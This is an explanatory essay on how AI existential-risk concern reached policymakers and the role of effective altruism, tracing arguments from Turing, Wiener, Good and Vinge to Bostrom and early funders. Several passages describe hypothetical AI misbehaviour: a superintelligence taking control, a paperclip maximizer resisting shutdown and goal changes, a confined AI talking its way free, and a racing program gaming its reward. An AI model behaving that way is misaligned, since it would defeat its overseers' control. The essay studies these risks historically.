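# How AI risk reached policy elites, and the part effective altruism played

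## What effective altruism is and how policy influence can be traced

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It took shape around 2009 and first focused on global poverty. Many members later came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They funded research on the risk, took jobs at AI companies and sought to advise governments. Over the same years, concern about AI risk spread from a few scientists and writers to the policy elite: ministers, legislators, senior officials and their advisers, along with the executives, scientists and donors who have regular access to them. By September 2026, the Pentagon was denouncing the movement by name, as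 Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Supporters and critics still disagree about how far effective altruists were responsible for the spread of concern about AI risk.

### From a drowning child to three causes

The movement's central moral idea comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972). The Australian philosopher Peter Singer was writing the essay in November 1971, while refugees from East Bengal were dying from lack of food and shelter. He proposed that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. He also gave a weaker version, which he thought sufficient for his purpose: people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, a man who passes a shallow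 pond and sees a child drowning in it should wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death.

Almost everyone accepts the case of the pond, and Singer argued that the principle behind it applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help. He conceded that donors once had reason to favour the poor of their own town, because they could better judge what those people needed, but he thought that fast transport and trained relief workers had removed that reason. He also rejected the argument that nobody need give more than £5 because the relief fund would have enough if everyone in a comfortable position gave that much. Most people will not give £5, he replied, and a donor who knows this can prevent more suffering by giving more. He concluded that sending money to famine relief is a duty, and that people who buy fashionable clothes instead do wrong.

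Donors who accept an obligation to give must still decide which charity to support. An Agence France-Presse explainer, carried by The Standard of Hong Kong in autumn 2026, dates the organised effort to answer that question to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Earlier evaluators had looked mainly at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. MacAskill had once worked as a street fundraiser. In an interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk (Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*), he recalled how readily passers-by signed up to give ten pounds a month, though none of them would have bought shares from a stranger on the same terms. MacAskill (2019),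 in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, records that seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011, when they were setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The movement now has three main causes: global poverty, the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and global catastrophic risk, which includes risk from AI. Singer's argument that physical distance makes no moral difference connects them. Someone who accepts it may come to think that a difference in species, or a gap of a few centuries, makes no moral difference either.

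### Utilitarians, longtermists and rationalists

MacAskill defines effective altruism as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then acting on the answer. As a first approximation, he takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everybody's counting equally. Critics often equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, the moral theory that people ought to do whatever produces the greatest total wellbeing. MacAskill acknowledges no such equivalence, and though the two are very similar, his definition neither obliges anyone to give nor permits anyone to violate rights to increase total wellbeing, so a Christian or a Kantian could accept it.

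MacAskill says openly that he designed the definition to match the movement's practice and to be acceptable to people of many moral views, so it should be read with some caution. He also consulted the movement's leaders, and in a 2015 survey 80 per cent of them opposed including any duty of sacrifice. Ordinary members were less sure. Asked in 2017 whether they saw effective altruism as an obligation or an opportunity, 56.5 per cent chose obligation or moral duty and 37.7 per cent chose opportunity. Two years earlier, when the survey also allowed the answer "both", only 21 per cent chose obligation alone. The movement is therefore wider than utilitarianism, though many of its members are still drawn to Singer's view that people ought to help others.

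Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who could ever live are not yet born. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger thesis, which Elliott Thornley's summary of their paper describes as the claim that what matters most about anything people do now is how it affects the far future. The thesis has two versions, one about which actions are best and one about what people ought to do. Many effective altruists accept some form of longtermism, while others give to malaria charities and have no settled view about the far future.

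The rationalist community is separate from effective altruism. It grew up online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, and its original subject was how to reason well. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, so the rationalists were worried about this before effective altruism had a name. Agence France-Presse describes heavy overlap between the two groups in membership and ideas, and credits the rationalists with much of EA's interest in AI. A historian who counts every rationalist as part of EA will therefore overstate what EA originated.

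### The arithmetic that leads to AI

Effective altruists commonly compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that would come from solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar represents, which is large when little is being spent. Multiplied together, the three give the good done per extra dollar. By these measures, AI risk looked like an attractive cause in the early 2010s, because extinction is as large as a problem can be and hardly anyone was working to prevent AI from causing it. The case was weakest on tractability, since nobody could say how much safety a dollar would buy. A cause also becomes less neglected as it draws money and attention.

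The reasoning relies on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The project will very likely have no effect, but there is a tiny chance that it prevents extinction.

For comparison, in May 2026 GiveWell recommended its largest grant to date, $276 million for insecticide-treated nets against malaria in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death averted. Saving 8,000 lives at that rate would cost about $33 million. If the extinction project costs less than this, it is more cost-effective than the nets. This comparison counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on longtermism.

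Counting future generations greatly changes the answer. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note that humanity would last over 200,000 more years if it survived as long as a typical mammalian species. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived 80 years each, 20 trillion people would live in that time. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk would then be worth 20 million lives, so the same $33 million would work out to less than two dollars per life.

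Most of the dispute is about the quality of the inputs. GiveWell's figure also relies on uncertain inputs. It estimates that malaria contributes to 56 per cent of deaths among under-fives in the country, and thinks that this could be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction. It also has to judge how many children would have slept under a net anyway (about a quarter) and what other funders would have done. The middle half of its modelled outcomes runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark it uses to compare programmes, and the low end is below the 6 times that GiveWell then required of a grant. In its general guidance, GiveWell (2017) warns that such estimates also depend on value judgments, such as how to weigh a rise in income against a death. It reports checking a widely used published estimate in 2011 and finding errors that had changed the result by a factor of around 100.

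GiveWell can at least test its guesses. Survey data from 2023 and 2024 suggested that earlier net campaigns in the Congo had cut child deaths roughly as predicted. In the extinction example, the population is known, but the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption chosen for convenience. If the true figure is one in a billion, the $33 million saves eight expected lives at about $4 million each, and the nets are a thousand times more cost-effective. Work meant to reduce the risk could also increase it. *The Economist*, in a 2026 editorial that the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, noted that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic to make AI safer, and judged that they had probably sped the technology up by adding competitors.

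*against longtermism*, an essay responding to a 2020 draft of the Greaves and MacAskill paper, objects more broadly that anyone willing to adjust the numbers can use this reasoning to defeat any charitable cause. That seems right about the version with trillions of future people, where almost any probability above zero is enough. The objection has less force against the version with 8 billion, where the answer depends on whether a particular project can plausibly shift the risk by a particular amount. MacAskill answers demands for harder evidence by saying that no randomised trial can establish the probability of extinction over the next two centuries, so people must estimate it by other means or ignore it.

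David Thorstad, a philosopher then at the same Oxford institute as Greaves and MacAskill, found a difficulty in the longtermist case. In *High risk, low reward* he argues that, across a range of assumptions, a high level of existential risk lowers the value of reducing it. Suppose that humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century, for ever. It can then expect to last about four more centuries, so the one-in-a-million reduction is worth some 40,000 lives instead of 20 million. To get back to 20 million, one has to believe that the danger is high now and will later fall to almost nothing. Some advocates believe that, but it is a further claim that needs its own defence.

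### Who the effective altruists are

The movement is small. In August 2026, Giving What We Can counted 11,153 signatories to *The 10% Pledge*, up from about 3,500 reported by MacAskill in 2019. The movement's most recent survey, from 2024, drew 2,078 respondents. Nolan and Forlini report that 70 per cent of them lean left, 68.8 per cent are male and 75 per cent are white, with a mean age of 32.4. These figures describe the people who chose to reply, and MacAskill cautioned that anybody could fill in the 2017 edition and that its statistics were suggestive at best.

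The same survey shows that the movement is more divided over causes than its reputation implies. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70 per cent of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and a similar share said the same of global health and poverty. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 36.6 per cent to helping people alive now. AI has risen steadily in the rankings since the survey first included it. Respondents who favoured deferring to mainstream experts tended to rank it lower, while highly engaged members favour it more than casual ones do. If the people who run the movement's organisations resemble its highly engaged members, those organisations will favour AI more than the membership does.

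### What would count as evidence of influence

Eleven thousand pledgers are too few to matter as a voting bloc, so any effect on governments must have come through money, jobs, ideas or personal access. Showing such an effect is harder than showing that effective altruists were present. It requires estimating their counterfactual influence, the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them. For example, the GiveWell grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million additional ones, because the Global Fund, an international health financier, would otherwise have bought and delivered some itself. Measuring influence on policy requires the same subtraction, but nobody publishes the calculation.

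Funding records, the firmest evidence, show who paid whom, when, and for what declared purpose. They can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since funders look for people who already agree with them. A donor's name doesn't show which cause the money supported. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy and long the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety (work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control), also paid $212 million of the $276 million for the Congolese nets.

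Staff placement shows access. A fellow in a senator's office or a researcher on an official panel can see drafts and speak in meetings, but may fail to persuade anyone, and may hold views that whoever pays their salary did not shape. Affiliation is also hard to determine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that he is not part of effective altruism, while Agence France-Presse describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it. An investigator's account of the movement's influence will look quite different depending on whether it includes him.

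Matching text is evidence closer to the policy decision. If an unusual phrase or numerical threshold appears in a think tank's paper and later in a bill, somebody probably copied it. But both drafters may have used a third document, or an official may have given the think tank the idea. Legislators also borrow wording for things they had already decided to do. And the earliest kind of influence, getting a subject onto the agenda, may leave no shared wording.

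Timing can rule out a causal claim, because a cause has to come before its effect, but it is much weaker as positive proof. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes two useful cases in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In the first, the public learned in March 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Some 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The interval is short, the demand was specific, and the company had an obvious reason to listen. The second case is less clear. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began publicly in early 2013, and late that year the states party to a United Nations weapons convention agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. But Belfield traces the campaign's roots to 2004 at the latest, which makes its success look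 much slower. Timing is also harder to interpret with AI because each new and more capable system gives officials a reason to worry that has nothing to do with lobbying.

Participants' testimony can supply what documents omit, such as who called whom and which argument persuaded people, but participants also have interests that can bias their accounts. Advocates want credit from their donors, officials like to present ideas as their own, and opponents gain by making a lobby look powerful. Belfield states in a footnote that the AI community proposed and advocated for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He belonged to that community and cites no official for the claim. It may well be true, but a minister's recollection or a dated memorandum would be stronger evidence.

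### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a name for experts who shape policy through what they know. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share beliefs about cause and effect, principles, standards for judging what is valid, and a common policy project. The usual example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Belfield applies the idea to AI researchers, using five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross under which such a community is more likely to persuade:

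1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them and the other actors.
3. The policy field is coherent: it concerns technical systems, respected quantitative data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts step in early, or while the process is still technocratic.
5. They are credible, and their coalition is more cohesive and more certain of its aims than its competitors.

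Belfield found all five conditions broadly favourable in 2020, with some doubt about the data, because nobody could yet measure the humanitarian effects of weapons that armies had not deployed. But his "AI community" is much wider than effective altruism. It includes engineers, graduate students and campaigners, some worried about biased algorithms and others about extinction, so his result cannot show what effective altruists achieved by themselves. The conditions also describe when persuasion is likely, and a company's lobbyists might meet several of them too.

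Effective altruists may not qualify as an epistemic community. They share beliefs, standards of argument and, on AI, something close to a common policy project, but it is less clear that they have recognised expertise. Many of the movement's leading figures trained in philosophy, and their standing on AI depended heavily on whether computer scientists would agree with them. Belfield expected the opportunity to narrow in any case. He thought that as the subject lost its novelty, the debate would become more political and its terms harder to change, and the AI community might not stay united.

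## Warnings without an audience in government, 1951 to 2011

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than effective altruism. Prominent mathematicians described the danger on the radio and in scientific journals in the 1950s and 1960s. Novelists, technology entrepreneurs and an Oxford philosopher later raised it too, but governments paid it very little attention before 2012.

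### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, raised the danger of thinking machines twice on the BBC in 1951. In one broadcast, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and asked where that would leave them. Even if people could keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he expected them to feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not think the danger was close. According to the essay *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought that such machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

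Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) for a discussion programme whose regular panel included two mathematicians and a philosopher from Manchester. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). He gave no reason why cleverer machines would seek control. He may also have been teasing his listeners. *Irony with a Point*, a study of the talk, stresses that he had in mind intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

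Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied much of the missing argument. He had studied control and communication in animals and machines, a field he named cybernetics, and felt a duty to warn people about its uses. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes turning from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". But an essay he wrote in 1949, predicting an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", went unpublished at the time, as the journalist John Markoff reported in the *New York Times*. A decade later he gave a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which he adapted for the journal *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

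Wiener began by disputing the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and so must always remain subject to its makers. Programs that played checkers could already review their past games and change the weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. A designer could therefore lose effective control even of a machine that could only play checkers.

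Wiener also warned that machines act so fast that people may work out how a machine did something only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. Turing had suggested cutting the power, but Wiener's argument implied that an off switch doesn't help people who don't know when to use it.

Speed matters because a machine may be pursuing the wrong purpose. Wiener compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realised that he should have stopped it. A machine programmed to conduct nuclear war would be worse. Nobody could train it on real examples, because enough of them would probably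 have wiped out humanity already, so programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. AI researchers now call this the alignment problem.

He also argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, citing clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. This is the weakest part of the article, because a machine, unlike a slave, may not have desires of its own. The rest of his case does not depend on it, since the bottle factory does harm while obeying its instructions perfectly.

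Wiener was vague about remedies. He wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, and scientists to use their imaginations before applying new powers, but he did not ask for a law, an agency or a budget. People in Washington presumably read *Science*, where the last page of his article also carried the start of a news report about a Senate subcommittee that hoped to educate the next president in the organisation of government.

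### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener's danger could arise from quite limited machines. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was interested in machines that could improve on themselves. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965):

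1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and the process could repeat.
4. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

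In 1962, a critic said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable, though he gave no calculation, that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

The machine's first improvement on human design follows almost by definition from the first two premises. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to keep the process going, which Good assumed without saying so. If the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine can redesign itself for ever without gaining more than 20 points in total. Whether real machines would face such diminishing returns is an empirical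 question, and nobody in 1965 had data on it.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He proposed, half in jest, to value the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he admitted that he did not know whether the value would be positive or negative. In 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper he called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That is a demanding condition, because a machine willing to give honest advice on its own control is already partly under control.

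Good's forecasts of timing were poor, and an official who had prepared by them would have been decades too early. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear before the century ended. He did better on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease.

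### Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. By his own account in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first put the idea of a technological "Singularity" into print in a magazine column in January 1983. Ten years later he set it out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He meant the point at which intelligence greater than human drives progress, so that existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Such intelligence might come from computers alone, large networks, people closely linked to computers, or biologically improved brains. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

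Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway process without facing its most disturbing consequences. The kind of machine Good had in mind, Vinge wrote, would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and humans might go extinct. He rejected two safeguards, confinement and built-in rules. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its captors could eventually devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, which competition would favour.

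Vinge wrote that progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because banning a form of automation would only ensure that someone else got it first. He thought people had some freedom to choose the starting conditions but admitted that the right choice might not be clear, so even an official who accepted his whole argument would have had no obvious reason to act.

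In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had recently co-chaired President Clinton's advisory committee on information technology. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but a small group with the right knowledge might be able to misuse these technologies. He called for relinquishment, or giving up research that was too dangerous, with inspections like those used in arms control and an ethical code for scientists.

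### The first organisations and their donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had done well in the internet business. He originally wanted to bring about superintelligent AI sooner, but he soon came to believe that it could be disastrous unless its designers gave it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem.

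Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's best-known donor from the mid-2000s and gave it more than $1 million in all. He also backed the Singularity Summit, a conference first held at Stanford in 2006. The founders of the AI company DeepMind met him through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first investors, so he was funding both warnings about superintelligence and an attempt to build it.

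The Future of Humanity Institute had a more prestigious home at Oxford, where the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. It was part of a new school that James Martin, a wealthy author of books on computing, had endowed. The institute studied humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one danger among several. Bostrom (2009) complained that people rarely think it important to have factually correct beliefs about humanity's future. Even in 2015, after his book *Superintelligence* had been widely read, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described the book's material as a "messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought.

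Neither institute owed its existence to effective altruism. Both predate GiveWell, and their founding money came from people who had grown rich through computing. The movement adopted AI as a cause later, when the arguments and two organisations already existed. The link to the early scientists is less direct. In a LessWrong post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a member of the site remarks that the 1960 article overlaps strongly with themes discussed there. Some rationalists had evidently reached Wiener's conclusions without reading him. Good's influence is easier to trace. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from Yudkowsky's institute, used his term "intelligence explosion" and recommended ways to make a controlled one more likely.

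### The computer scientists' verdict

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked the panel to consider the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties, and whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell, but nobody from Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's institute.

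The panel split into three groups, on long-term control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of email, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group on long-term control suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to more immediate problems. These included malicious software that could learn about its victims, and liability when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen.

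Despite their scepticism, the panellists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. But the interim report gives no probability and does not identify which of Good's premises the panellists rejected, so readers have to take their scepticism on authority. A book of essays reprinted the report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with a comment that nobody need "cry in the wilderness" about the Singularity because more people would join the work in time. The panel had one lasting result. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces that long-running project to the panel.

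### Why officials did not respond

At least two American government publications of the period mention superhuman machines. NASA co-sponsored the symposium for which Vinge wrote his 1993 paper, and published the paper in the proceedings. The paper predicted that the human era would end within a few decades, but publishing it did not commit NASA to that view. In the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, Congress required the national nanotechnology programme to consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence exceeding human capacity. The act has no provision on loss of control or extinction.

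Officials seldom record why they ignored something, so explaining their inattention involves some guesswork. The most obvious reason is that the machines described in the warnings did not exist. Britain's best-known official assessment of AI, written by the mathematician James Lighthill for the Science Research Council in 1973, was about how little the field had achieved. As late as 2009, Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly found their progress somewhat disappointing. By contrast, the biologists at the first Asilomar meeting could already modify genetic material and had recently observed a moratorium on some experiments.

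Officials also had few recognised experts urging them to act. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and neither left behind an organisation devoted to the danger. By 2009 the people most worried about it were a self-taught writer, a philosopher and some novelists, while the leading professional society's panel thought the danger remote.

The warnings' association with science fiction was itself a difficulty. Good found it curious that people so seldom discussed the control of an ultraintelligent machine outside science fiction, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Few civil servants could safely agree with him in public. Members of the later AAAI panel associated fears of losing control with popular novels and films.

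Joy does not fit these explanations well. He was a distinguished engineer with recent access to the White House, and he asked for something specific. His example suggests that standing and access were not enough, at least for someone who wanted to halt research in three promising fields. Congress backed one of those fields, authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years in the same act that mentioned superhuman AI.

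## Scientists, donors and the first official reports, 2012 to 2016

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the House of Commons each published a report on artificial intelligence. Both reports raised the possibility of machines at least as intelligent as people, and both drew on the work of institutes that studied the danger such machines might pose. A few years earlier, officials had shown almost no interest in that danger. The argument had changed little since Good and Vinge, but by 2016 it had the support of eminent scientists, a widely read book and $10 million from the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

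### Cambridge and the physicists

Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Price, a philosopher, later recalled sharing a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011, when Tallinn said that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. In *Our Final Century* (2003), written before effective altruism existed, he had given civilisation roughly even odds of surviving to 2100, mainly because of what people might do with new technology. He also sat in the House of Lords, so ministers already knew him.

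In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article on superintelligent machines with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes their warning of machines "out-inventing human researchers" and "developing weapons we cannot even understand". They argued that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

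They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the question. They named the Cambridge centre, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute until it was renamed in 2013), and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just founded with Tallinn and three others. The article therefore partly promoted its authors' allies. Critics could point out that three of the four authors had no special expertise in AI, but Russell did.

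### Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good had described how such a machine might arise, and Bostrom concentrated on what it would do. His case has two main premises. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. The second is that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources, protect themselves and prevent anyone from changing their goals.

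The best-known example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from every other activity, and people try to stop it. It resists because being stopped would mean fewer paper clips, and it probably wins because it is much cleverer than they are. Nobody has to program it to be hostile or to want to survive. Wiener's bottle factory, by comparison, ruined its owner but would not have resisted being switched off. Bostrom had given a reason why cleverer machines might take control, which Turing had not done in his broadcast.

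The premises cover what a machine with a fixed goal would have reason to do, but not whether engineers will build machines that pursue a single goal so relentlessly. Brookings describes a program that developers trained to collect points in a computer racing game, expecting it to win the race. It went round in circles collecting points instead. That is good evidence that people specify goals badly, but the program did nothing to stop anyone switching it off.

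Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had also surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 about when human-level AI would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Most respondents had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general intelligence, so they were probably more willing than their colleagues to take human-level AI seriously.

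In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo objected to the way Bostrom and others framed the problem. He observed that recognised scholars and industry leaders now endorsed the prospect of superintelligence, but treated the danger as a technical failure to give machines the right goals. He imagined that engineers had solved that problem and that every machine worked as its company intended. Companies that kept more of their earnings would outgrow the others, so competition would favour those that paid the least in wages, dividends and taxes. Machines would replace senior managers and eventually make owners redundant too, and most people could end up destitute without any machine malfunctioning.

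Pueyo's argument is as speculative as the paper clip scenario, and he admits that the uncertainty is vast. But he probably identified one reason why the idea of AI risk found sponsors. Treating AI risk as a technical problem gave computer scientists something to work on, and it did not require donors who had grown rich from technology to question how they had made their money.

### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

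In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a private conference in Puerto Rico, along with economists, lawyers and staff of the institutes that Hawking and his co-authors had named. The conference produced an open letter, which asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Thousands of people eventually signed it, including Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009.

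The letter did not mention extinction or ask for regulation. An accompanying list of research priorities covered unemployment, the legal liability of driverless cars, autonomous weapons and computer security, as well as the control of superintelligent machines. Someone who thought Bostrom's scenario absurd could sign in good conscience. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has repeatedly played down the danger of extinction, signed it. The letter shows that the field had come to regard safety research as respectable, but it is weak evidence that the signatories feared a catastrophe.

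Days later Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research of this kind. The institute held an open competition, received about 300 applications and in July announced 37 projects that would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, added nearly $1.2 million because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. The institute kept the rest of the money for later work.

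Most of the grants went to university researchers. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford would study how machines could learn what people want by observing their behaviour, and one at Carnegie Mellon would work on systems that explain their own decisions. Other recipients studied the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. MIRI received a grant for work on superintelligence. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under Bostrom. Academics who had been wary of the subject could now get funding through a competition with outside reviewers.

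### Karnofsky's objections and his change of mind

GiveWell had been much slower to back this work, though its co-founder Holden Karnofsky never ridiculed the subject. In a blog post before the 2010 Singularity Summit, GiveWell (2010) called AI's risks and potential benefits enormous and said it was a shame that many people laughed off discussion of them. But it did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

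Tallinn tried to persuade Karnofsky the following year, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped that researchers would develop "tripwires", mechanisms that an advanced AI would not notice and that would shut it down if it misbehaved. He conceded that it was hard to assess the value of such tools when nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

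Karnofsky gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, where he argued that the institute's work might make a catastrophe more likely (Karnofsky, 2012). The institute wanted to develop a theory that would let programmers build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals were in harmony with human wishes. Even if it succeeded by its own standards, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof that the machine was safe, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The proof might rest on a faulty definition of safety, as often happens in cryptography, or the machine might have a flawed model of the world that became apparent only after it had begun changing things. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the errors, and that this plan could not be tested.

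He also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky divided the work of such a program into two steps:

1. Calculate which action would do most to maximise some quantity, given the available data.
2. Either show the result to a person (a "tool") or carry out the action (an "agent").

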